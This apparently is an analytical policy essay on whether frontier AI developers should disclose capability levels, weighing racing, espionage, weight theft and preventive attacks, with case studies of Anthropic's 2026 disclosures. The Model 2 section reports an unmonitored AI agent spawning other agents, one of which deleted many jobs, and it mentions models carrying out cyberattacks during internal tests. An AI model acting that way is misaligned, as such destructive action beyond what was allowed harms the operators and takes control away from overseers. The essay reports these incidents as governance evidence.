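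The two-company model gives some support to this idea. If every advance reached both companies at once, racing would raise a company's profit only at the rate α − β. In the moderate example, cheating would then be worthwhile only at hazards below 0.1, where the companies would still race because even shared progress is profitable. From 0.1 to 0.2, they could pace regardless of the lag, without threatening each other.

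That remaining race could be faster than before. Companies that had fallen behind could catch up, and each could build on the others' discoveries instead of repeating their failed experiments. There would also be more companies to persuade to slow down. Even a company with no hope of a lasting lead might keep improving its models, since customers pay for better ones.

The effect of sharing on speed is therefore uncertain and depends on what else governments do. In Plan A, sharing is part of an arms control deal under which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together, so they can stop developers from using the shared research too quickly. Without such limits, sharing alone may not slow anyone down.

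Companies would also give up far more by sharing than by disclosing their capability levels. A company that published only its level would keep its model, its methods and most of the reward for being ahead.

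## What a disclosed level gives foreign rivals and thieves

When a developer announces a model's capability level, foreign governments and thieves learn it too. A rival might respond by building a similar model sooner, a frightened government might sabotage the company, and a thief might try to steal the weights. The level alone mainly gives them a reason to try harder, since it includes very little information that would help them succeed.

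### What a rival learns

*'Winning' AI Arms Races*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, argues that once one country shows off human-level AI, other countries know it is possible, learn more and more about how to build it, and feel they must build their own "before it's too late". Gwern has in mind a finished system that everyone can see. A reported capability level is less dramatic, but a rival could still learn from it that a result is possible, get a hint about which research direction works, and see how far behind it is. The rival's managers could also use the report to argue for more money.

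Proof that something is possible helps most when people have begun to doubt it. Suppose a rival has ten candidate methods for reaching some level, each takes a month to test, and its researchers see a 50% chance that one of them works. After seven failures, the chance that one of the last three works is 23%, and managers might cancel the project. If another company now announces that it has reached the level, and the rival is confident that the company used one of the ten methods, the project is two months from success on average. Most announcements remove far less doubt, because developers already expect models to keep improving along familiar trends. News that a model had proved the Riemann hypothesis would be an exception, because it would surprise them.

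Knowing the right direction would help more. If the rival were already certain that one of its ten methods worked, it would need 5.5 months on average to find it. Ruling out five of them would cut that to three months. But a disclosed level alone rules out very few methods. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it published test scores showing that the model was good. It also explained that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had taught o1 to reason at length before answering, which gave competitors a direction to pursue that the scores did not. Four months later, China's DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way.

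Learning how far behind it is doesn't help a rival build anything, though it may persuade the rival to spend more or to give up. A well-informed rival would probably find a bare capability level most useful as an argument for more funding, and next as proof that the result is possible. Knowing which research direction the company took would help more than either, but publishing only a level reveals almost nothing about that.

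Chinese developers would have trouble spending extra money on what they need most, advanced chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a shortage of these chips is the main thing holding them back, and cites an estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Anthropic is not neutral, since it competes with these developers and campaigns for tighter export controls, but *2028* also quotes Chinese executives who complain about the same shortage.

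According to Anthropic, Chinese companies have stayed close partly by evading export controls and partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. A reported level would give Beijing another reason to tolerate smuggling, but it would not provide any chips. It would not help with distillation either, because outsiders can't query an internal model. Releasing a model therefore helps a foreign competitor much more than disclosing the level of an internal one. American competitors would benefit more than foreign ones from an argument for more funding, because they can legally buy the best chips.

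### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Kokotajlo once opposed announcing major advances because he thought it would make rivals race harder. In April 2025, he explained in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* why he had changed his mind. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected the first company that built AGI to keep it secret for months while using it to automate research. He guessed that companies then typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first appeared internally.

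He now thought that rivals would race about as hard as they could, whatever anyone announced. He also expected the Chinese Communist Party to find out what was happening even if the American public did not. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared that Congress would cut its funding, but they failed to hide it from Stalin, who knew more about it than Congress did.

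If AI follows the same pattern, a rival's spies will learn what secrecy hides from a country's own legislators. Kokotajlo concedes that openness would let bad actors learn some things sooner, but adds in a footnote that company leaders and the executive branch are prone to exaggerate this harm. Beijing would learn little from a published level that it didn't already know from spying and hacking.

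Soviet spies had been reporting on the bomb for years, and their reports had informed Soviet scientists, but Stalin gave his own project top priority only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Two weeks later he put a special committee in charge of it, with sweeping powers over people and materials. The parallel with disclosing an AI test score is loose, because a score is much less persuasive than a destroyed city and the end of the war had also freed resources. Still, a rival government can know something from its spies long before it acts on it, and public disclosure could prompt it to act.

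Kokotajlo wanted companies to promise to do much more than disclose a capability level. Once a model reached agreed scores, its developer would publish its best internal results on every capability of interest and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to its internal models. The developer would also publish a safety case arguing that it was not endangering the public, and let employees criticise the case openly. Kokotajlo said he was not confident in any particular set of recommendations.

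A reader commenting online on the essay objected that these measures would greatly speed up other American companies and makers of open-weight models by pointing them towards the right research, helping them raise very large investments and allowing distillation. The reader also doubted that American companies spied on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so Kokotajlo's argument that rivals would find out anyway might not apply to them.

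Most of that objection concerns the rest of the package. Rivals need access to the model to distill it, and they can learn more about research direction from employees who talk about how they use the model than from a score. Of the effects the objection raises, only the one on investment comes from disclosing the level itself.

A reply in the comments argued that people in the industry and their investors basically know what is happening already. They lack a credible source, so everyone else can dismiss the rumours as hype. This is a good argument for disclosure, because legislators find it harder to ignore an official figure than a rumour. But a credible figure would also make it harder for officials in Beijing to dismiss the rumours.

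The reader who had objected accepted that more transparency would probably increase spending on safety, but saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would reduce it. The reader also worried that, if careful companies protect their information best, a transparency rule would take more from them than from reckless companies that already leak. The reader suspected that the real disagreement was over how large the speed-up would be, which neither side estimated.

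Kokotajlo has since moved further towards openness, and in 2026 he discussed *AI 2040*'s plan to make AI research public on Lawfare's podcast.

### How many secrets would leak

In a July 2026 supplement to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project compared four regimes under which the United States and China would regulate AI together. For the three that allow research to continue, it gave rough estimates of the share of companies' unpublished methods that would leak.

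| Regime | Who could see the research | Share of methods leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public sees nearly all code and experiments, but not the weights or much of the training data | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors work inside a secure site and can leave it, and the public gets redacted reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors stay inside the site and can't send information out | About 14% |
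| Shutdown | Nobody does large-scale AI research | No new methods to leak |

These are guesses by people who say they are not security experts. The guesses are also about sites that Chinese auditors would be allowed to enter, which are very different from an American company today. The AI Futures Project prefers total research transparency, even though that option leaks the most, because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects using the leaked methods. It would still guard the weights closely, because leaked weights would greatly speed up secret projects and make misuse easier.

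All three percentages are about methods, and the supplement gives no figure for capability levels. Under filtered transparency, auditors' reports would include the models' current capabilities, but the group expects most leaks of methods to come from researchers who leave with ideas in their heads. Filtered transparency leaks 33 percentage points more than algorithmic security, and the capability reports probably account for only a small part of that difference, because nobody can work out a training method from a score.

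Researchers at American companies go home every evening and often change employers, so a company loses methods even if it refuses to publish its capability levels. Publishing the levels would add little to that loss. The AI Futures Project also considers test results much less informative than using a model directly, which limits what either the public or a competitor can do with a published level.

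The estimates could still matter to the disclosure of capability levels if it led to demands for methods, as OpenAI's mathematics olympiad result did. A company that fully met such demands would go from revealing almost none of its methods to most of them.

### Whether a reported lead invites an attack

A government that learns of a rival's lead might try to destroy that lead instead of catching up. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on competition between the United States and China, proposes that Washington consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China comes close to AGI first. If American analysts can suggest this, Chinese planners can presumably consider similar strikes on American data centres.

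*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Burdette and Demelash of the think tank RAND, examines what might lead a state to attack. The newsletter Import AI quotes their finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and more likely still if they expect change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. A disclosed level could strengthen several of these beliefs, especially if a company reports that AI now does most of its research. According to RAND, uncertainty can increase the pressure to act, but it can also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they can't measure.

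Leaders act on what they believe about AI, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller makes this point in a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) and describes three ways to avert an attack. A state can make its projects hard to hit, for example by hiding them, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival, for example through transparency. A country that hides its data centres and keeps its AI's capabilities secret will find it hard to convince anyone that it poses no threat.

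The opposite view is that disclosure prevents attacks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states will not let a rival take a decisive lead in AI. States would sabotage the rival's projects first, starting with spying and covert interference and, if those failed, going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that rumours could make a state fear a harmless project, and they expect transparency to make attacks less likely.

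A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose a state would lose 100 units if a rival gained a decisive lead, and 30 if it launched a preventive attack, which would always succeed. The state attacks if it thinks the rival has more than a 30% chance of gaining that lead.

- If the state thinks the chance is 40% and can't find out more, it always attacks. If its estimate is accurate, six of every ten attacks hit a rival that was no threat. With honest disclosure it would attack only in the four cases where the lead was real.
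- If the state thinks the chance is 20% and can't find out more, it never attacks. With disclosure it would attack in the two cases out of ten where the lead was real.

Disclosure therefore prevents attacks when governments are already very afraid, but can cause them when governments are calm. The United States and China do not bomb each other's data centres, which suggests that both are still fairly calm. Announcing an ordinary lead of a few months is unlikely to change that. An honest report of a sudden, enormous lead would be dangerous, though a rival's spies might discover the lead anyway.

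The argument for disclosure gets stronger as fear grows, because states cannot reliably judge each other's progress from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are unreliable signs. American officials might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was pulling ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. They might also miss real progress, as many of them did before DeepSeek built R1 with much less infrastructure than American companies used. Disclosing an accurate capability level would correct both mistakes.

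Disclosure would also give foreign governments less reason to spy. As AI Frontiers notes, a spy checking a rival's progress can easily steal its secrets as well. A government that trusted a published level could learn what it needed without breaking into anything. But it might not trust the figure, because a country that fears sabotage has good reason to understate its progress, and a company raising money has good reason to overstate its own. American officials would also learn nothing about Chinese models from American disclosure, and Anthropic reports that Chinese developers, who used to publish many of their models, seem to be keeping their best ones private.

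States would probably need some way to check each other's claims. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that they could agree to monitor each other's projects. They could also cut back their AI infrastructure, so that a state that broke an agreement would need longer to build dangerous AI. A rival that received one alarming report would then have more time to investigate before deciding whether to attack.

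Even with perfect reporting, the states would still have to agree on which level was too high. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI, argues that the limits in the deterrence plan are unclear and that states have no way to monitor them. Named capability levels could make the limits clearer. They would also show a company exactly where the limits were, and it might keep its test results just below one while improving its AI in ways the test did not measure.

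In a later AI Frontiers article, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer critics by arguing that powerful states are likely to threaten sabotage whether or not anyone designs a system of deterrence, so the task is to make those threats less dangerous. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) gives some support to the claim about sabotage. In its simplest model, the United States and China each choose once between cooperation and sabotage, and both choose sabotage even though cooperation would bring more growth. Disclosure could not help in that game, because sabotage is the better choice for each side whatever the other does. It could help only if the two countries played repeatedly and each could respond to the other's past choices.

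Other researchers prefer not to rely on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and to prepare defences against a rival's AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience would make disclosure safer, because a government gains little by attacking a company that could quickly resume work elsewhere.

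Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, both contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, disagree about whether openness is enough. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which no state knows what its rivals can do, and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners. Kreps could therefore welcome an announcement that makes a race both clearer and faster, which Brundage could not.

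### What a thief needs

To steal a model's weights, a thief has to know which company has a model worth stealing, find where it keeps the weights, and get in and copy them while they are still valuable. A disclosed level identifies the target and helps a little with timing, because it shows that the model now exists. It doesn't help with finding the weights or getting them out, which are the hard parts.

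Knowing a model's test score would not help a thief copy its weights any faster. If a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, its weights take up a terabyte. The AI Futures Project's plan for total transparency would limit the data leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a thief would need almost 12 days to copy the weights, even if he could use the whole connection.

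Disclosing a capability level could still affect how hard a thief tries. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, sorts attackers into five classes. The top two both consist of the world's most capable state agencies and differ mainly in how important the operation is to the agency. A standard operation might involve 100 people, a year of work and $10 million, while a top-priority one might involve 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion. Announcing a big enough jump in capability could make a company's weights a top priority, raising the threat it faces from the fourth class to the fifth.

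How useful a disclosed level is to a thief depends on how well the thief already knows the industry. Suppose an agency can mount only one large operation, each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and four companies look equally attractive. If the agency picks one at random, the best model has a 5% chance of being stolen. If the companies publish their levels, the agency attacks the leader, whose risk rises to 20%. The agency is no more likely to steal a model, but if it succeeds, it gets the best one.

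The increase is smaller if the agency already has a good idea of who is ahead, as major intelligence services probably do, and it disappears if the agency can attack all four companies. Criminals and smaller states know less, so they learn more from a published level, but they are less able to break in or to get enough chips to run a stolen model on a large scale.

An agency that waits for the announcement may also be too late. Open-weight models trail the leading models by half a year, so if a theft takes a year to plan and carry out, the agency could end up with a model little better than one it could download for free. A serious thief therefore has reason to get inside the leading companies early and stay there, whatever those companies have announced. A disclosed level is most useful to a thief who already has that access and is deciding when to use it.

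### Companies that are already targets

Recent intrusions did not depend on knowing any model's capability level. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). The agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said it had exposed no weights or source code, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

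In the same month, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (TechSpot, *OpenAI employee arrested*, 2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

Intrusions like these can reveal capability levels as a by-product. Staff discuss new models in messages and meetings, and anyone who can read or overhear them will learn more than they would from a published score. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single flaw in an iPhone, or in the messaging service Slack, could let a state spy on a company's AI work. In 2025, AI Frontiers called security at even the biggest American AI companies "shockingly lax", though it noted some signs of improvement.

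All this supports Kokotajlo's view that the most capable foreign governments would learn little from disclosure. It is weaker evidence that disclosure does no harm. Neither of the October cases involved the theft of weights, which companies guard more closely than their messages. A thief who can already read a company's messages may still need years and a great deal of money to steal its weights, and a public announcement could help justify that spending.

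A declared level can also strengthen a company's defences. Several developers have policies that require better security once a model reaches a certain level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stricter protections under its own policy, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. A company can tighten security without telling anyone, but a public declaration makes it harder to skip the improvements quietly, because employees, customers and regulators know they are due.

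In the example with four companies, the leader would have to cut the thief's chance of success from 20% to 5% to cancel the effect of disclosure. If the agency already knew who was ahead, disclosure would not raise the risk of theft, and any improvement in security would lower it. A company may need months to improve its defences, but a foreign agency can change its priorities on the day of the announcement. A company that expects to build a model worth stealing can avoid this delay by strengthening its security before it discloses its capability level.

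## What followed when Anthropic revealed two unreleased models

In 2026 Anthropic twice published details of a model it was not putting on general sale. In April it described Claude Mythos Preview, which selected partners could use, and in August it revealed Model 2, which it kept inside the company. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of announcing a capability level from the effect of letting outsiders use the model, although Mythos Preview was also a much bigger advance.

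| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff begin using Mythos Preview |
| March 26 | A leaked draft reveals that the model exists |
| April 7 | Anthropic describes the model and announces access for partners, and unauthorised users get in the same day |
| June 2 | President Trump signs an order creating a voluntary framework for vetting models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a limited version of the stronger Mythos 5 |
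| June 12 | The US government bars foreign nationals from using either model |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions |
| August 14 | Anthropic reveals Model 2 |
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| November 5 | METR publishes its review of Anthropic's August report |

### The Mythos Preview system card

A system card is a developer's account of what a model can do and how safe it seems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages and was the first the company had published for a model without a general release. It includes scores on tests of coding, mathematics, science and hacking, the results of a staff survey, and the model's place on Anthropic's general index of capability. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview could, on its own, find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers,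 and gave this as the main reason for restricting the model. The company also published a separate report on the risk that the model would take harmful actions by itself.

Anthropic revealed much less about how it had built the model. The section on training describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of internet text, other datasets and text written by other models. It does not give the model's size, design or the computing power used. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic wrote that the model's gains were above the previous trend and attributed them to something other than AI speeding up its research. The summary doesn't name the cause. A rival could conclude that Anthropic had made an advance, but would have learned little about what it was.

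Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. The company had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems.

### The leak and the break-in

The model's existence stayed secret for only the first 30 days of internal use. On March 26, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft of the announcement, in which Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft also set out the plan to give defenders early access. Anyone who read the article knew the most alarming claim 12 days before the system card appeared, so the official disclosure can't be given all the credit or blame for what happened in April.

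On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported on April 23 that the group guessed where the model was online using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor. They used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic found no evidence that they had affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

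Anthropic's August report seems to describe the same episode. According to a summary by the Chinese news outlet 机器之心, *刚刚，Anthropic报告泄露Model 2，比Mythos 5更强的内部模型* (2026), a few contract data labellers exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get keys to Anthropic's models. The route worked for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic shut it down within 90 minutes of an outside tip. Two weeks also passed between the announcement and Bloomberg's report. If the episodes are the same, the route was probably open before April 7.

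This is the clearest case of a disclosure attracting intruders, since the group acted the same day. The announcement probably gave them a reason to try, but the system card's test scores did not help them get in. They needed a contractor's access and a good guess about a web address, and both came from the way Anthropic worked with outside companies. They gained use of the model, which Anthropic could cut off, but not its weights.

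### Rival models by June

By late June, OpenAI had made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, and it outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) judged that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, so a rival that stayed on the old trend would not have caught up until around November.

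OpenAI may have sped up in response to Anthropic's announcement, but there are more ordinary explanations. A new frontier model usually takes many months to build, so OpenAI had probably begun much of the work before April. A model can also score higher because it refuses fewer hacking requests, without being more skilled. Ho also found it unclear whether Mythos Preview was much better in practice at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, so Anthropic's lead may have been small on some tests.

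Of OpenAI's actions, making its model more permissive looks most like a reaction. Anthropic was offering security teams a powerful tool, and OpenAI would have had good commercial reasons to offer them one too. If that was the motive, OpenAI was responding to Anthropic's partner programme. Publishing only a test score would not have put the same pressure on competitors, because customers can't switch to a model they can't use.

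China's GLM-5.2 also came out in June. Axios reported that it matched the agentic abilities of Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.4 by about the usual margin for an open-weight model, so its release is no sign that the Mythos announcement sped up Chinese developers. Any speedup would have been hard to detect, because the ten weeks between the announcement and the release were too short for new money or stolen methods to show up in a finished model. Product launches also don't show whether Beijing changed its spending or its orders to its spies.

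American officials were still guessing about China's position. In June, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the US lead at six to nine months. Alex Stamos, who once led security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers might well have very good models they had not shown anyone.

### The June withdrawal order

The executive branch knew about Mythos Preview without the system card, because Anthropic had already given the model to government organisations for testing. The public announcement mattered more to people outside that circle, such as state officials. In April, California's cybersecurity centre, CAL-CSIC, issued a public bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), which described the partner programme. The bulletin relied on Reuters for news of the unauthorised access, even though it came out through the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential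 summaries under SB 53.

President Trump signed his executive order on vetting advanced models eight weeks after the system card appeared. The announcement may have helped prompt the order, since both concerned national security. But California's law was already in force by then, and H.R. 8094, the transparency bill, had been before Congress since March. Politicians would probably have paid more attention to frontier models in 2026 even if Anthropic had said nothing.

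On June 12, the government went much further and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Chen's *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline but complained that the directive did not specify the security concern, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to use a transparent process set out in law.

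The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions 18 days later, after reviewing the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Lawfare's October analysis adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The timing suggests that release, more than disclosure, prompted the order. The government and the public had known for nine weeks that Anthropic had a model with dangerous hacking skills, and the government had let staff and partners keep using it. It intervened three days after a version of the stronger Mythos 5 went on general sale. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained, which may have made officials more nervous, but the system card for Mythos Preview had made the same claim about that model in April.

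Still, the order also applied inside the company, because it covered foreign employees. Davidson and colleagues worry that nobody could respond to a secret lead in time, and here the executive branch restricted a model within three days of its release. They also worry that a president could take control of AI in the name of national security. The government forced a company to withdraw its models and gave no public explanation, though it did not seize them. If only the executive branch had been informed, Congress and the courts would have been poorly placed to question such an order.

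### Model 2 on two scales

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, mentions two internal models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 overall, though slightly weaker in some areas. Anthropic wrote that this improvement was smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

On Anthropic's general index, Model 2 was about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* estimates this lead at about a month of progress. The lead was far larger on CoBench, a test of whether a model could replace the company's researchers. Its 449 problems come from Anthropic's own research and engineering. The model has to find the cause of each problem using only the code, logs, messages and documents that existed before staff solved it. Model 2 scored 62.8% and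 Mythos 5 50.3%, according to 机器之心.

That is about 56 extra problems, too many to attribute to chance. Anthropic estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5 scored 34.7 points below that, and Model 2 closed more than a third of the gap. A regulator who received only the general index would have seen a one-month lead and might not have looked further.

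The comparison with Mythos 5 somewhat overstates Model 2's lead. Model 2 beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 points, but it beat the best earlier result, the older Mythos Preview's 54.8% on the same test, by only 8. Mythos 5 may have scored lower than its predecessor by chance, since a difference of that size is not unusual with 449 problems. Mowshowitz suspects that the general index understates Model 2, because Anthropic would have had little reason to give an internal research model a full range of general skills.

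Anthropic did not publish Model 2's size, training cost or design, or say whether it shared weights with Mythos 5. "Model 2" may not be its real code name. The company had not run all its normal pre-release tests on the model, and admitted that it was less confident about the model's abilities as a result. It also removed one safety incident from the report entirely, on public safety grounds.

### The response to Model 2

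机器之心 published a detailed summary at 6:42 on Saturday morning in Beijing, when it was still Friday evening in Washington. The summary included both scores, the 85% mark and a list of what Anthropic had left out. Its main conclusion was that the real frontier may now appear first inside the laboratories. A developer that tells the American public something should assume that Chinese developers will learn it the same day.

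Some rivals may have already guessed that Anthropic had an unreleased model. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, and that an unreleased model was responsible for one of them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes this disclosure but dates it to June. Companies also know that their competitors train models they don't sell. The new information in August was how good this one was, and its lead on the general index was modest.

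OpenAI doesn't seem to have abandoned its precautions after learning about Model 2. In mid-August it was delaying GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, and it released Astra only in early September. But nobody outside OpenAI knows when it would have released Astra if it hadn't known about Model 2, or whether it trained its next model any faster. One AI analyst did tell Axios that if everyone else slowed down, Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first. If executives shared that reasoning, a joint slowdown could be harder to sustain.

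Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 only 18 days after revealing Model 2. It said they had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models it had released. The August report described the company's models as they stood on July 15, so Model 2's lead was at least a month old when readers learned of it.

No break-in aimed at Model 2 is publicly known. Anthropic had not offered the model to partners, so attackers could not reach it through one, and the model's smaller lead made it a less attractive target. Nothing connects Cathedral's October intrusion to the August announcement. Attempts by foreign intelligence services would be much harder to detect and could stay hidden for years.

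### What METR learned that the public did not

The August report did lead to outside scrutiny, though by an evaluator to which Anthropic had given access. METR read a private version and reviewed its section on automated research. According to the public version, AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's threshold for an early warning was a doubling, under wording it had revised in the same report.

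According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in the private version was just below two, and the company added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold.

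Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but a reader could have taken it to mean a speed-up of 1.3 as easily as 1.97. METR publicly corrected that impression almost 12 weeks later. Without METR's access, it might never have been corrected. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could also have requested an outside review of the report, but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz.

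Anthropic's redactions suggest what the company considers dangerous to reveal. It published Model 2's scores but removed most of the strongest evidence from METR's separate study of its research speed. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company could also give that reason to protect its commercial interests, but Anthropic's choices fit the view that rivals gain much more from knowing how a developer works than how well its model scores.

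### How compulsory disclosure could differ

Anthropic chose when to reveal both models and what to include. It presumably would not have published a figure that it expected to cause a theft or help a competitor overtake it. A disclosure law would apply even when a company thought disclosure was a bad idea, so the harm could be greater than in these two cases. The benefits could be greater too, because the executives most worth watching are unlikely to volunteer the information. These cases can't show whether a law would expose a plot, because Anthropic was not hiding one.

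The two cases also did not create the situation that worries race theorists most, in which two developers discover that they are almost equal in capability. That would require both companies to publish their capability levels. OpenAI could compare Model 2 with its own internal models in August, but Anthropic learned nothing in return. If four companies had to report in the same month, all of them and the public would learn where each company stood.

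They would need a common test, however, and CoBench could not be one because it depends on Anthropic's private code and messages. Anthropic would probably not let OpenAI run a model on them. A law could instead require each company to build a similar test from its own work. Outsiders could then follow one company's progress from year to year, but a score of 63% at Anthropic might mean something quite different from 63% at Google. Each company could also choose easier or harder problems.

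A law that required companies to disclose only capability would not cover some of the most useful material that Anthropic volunteered. The August report describes an employee who gave an open-ended task to an unmonitored AI agent on computers that held highly sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs before the company noticed. A regulator could not have learned this from test scores. A company required to publish its scores might decide that was enough and stop volunteering other information.

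Two cases are also far too few to measure a rare danger. If one disclosure in five led to a serious theft, there would still be a 64% chance that two disclosures led to none.

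## Reporting coarse capability tiers in place of exact results

A disclosure law could require less than Anthropic disclosed voluntarily in August 2026. Each developer would publish only a broad capability tier, such as "between 160 and 180" on some index, and keep the exact results confidential. The aim is to let the public notice a dangerous lead without giving rivals and thieves enough detail to act on. How well this works depends on where the tier boundaries are and who can change them.

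### How a tier scheme works

A tier scheme needs a capability to measure, boundaries between tiers, someone to certify each model's tier, and a rule about what to publish. AI companies already use similar tiers in their safety frameworks. Reaching a capability threshold, such as OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity, is supposed to trigger stronger precautions.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, and one covers automated research. They describe what AI can do instead of setting a score, so deciding whether a model has reached one takes a lot of judgement.

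Anthropic can meet the research threshold in two ways. The first is if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is if AI capabilities are improving, or about to improve, at twice the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. The second also requires that automation is a plausible cause and that further acceleration looks likely.

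Anthropic sets these boundaries and certifies the results itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each risk report and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The public version gives the company's conclusion on each threshold and its reasoning, but leaves out some evidence. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Trust requests one. Otherwise, it must arrange one only if it has concluded that a model crossed the research threshold and has redacted so much of the public version that readers can't judge the risk themselves.

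People who see only the conclusion can't tell whether good evidence supports it. METR reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A published tier would have hidden the flaws in Anthropic's evidence, so someone outside the company needs to see the exact results.

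### Boundaries at 140, 160 and 180

Suppose a law sets tier boundaries at 140, 160 and 180 on a general index, and four companies have internal models that score 158, 161, 162 and 179. The models at 158 and 162 fall in different tiers, although they are only four points apart. The models at 161 and 179 share a tier despite an 18-point gap. If the index rises by 14 points a year, as Epoch AI's has recently, four points is about three and a half months of progress and 18 points is more than 15 months.

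Each company knows its own score, so it can learn more from a rival's tier than the public can. The company at 162 knows that the one at 158 is between 2 and 22 points behind. If it treats every score in that tier as equally likely, its best guess is 12 points, three times the real gap. The company at 161 knows only that the leader scored between 160 and 180. Its best guess is nine points behind, half the real gap, and it can't rule out being slightly ahead.

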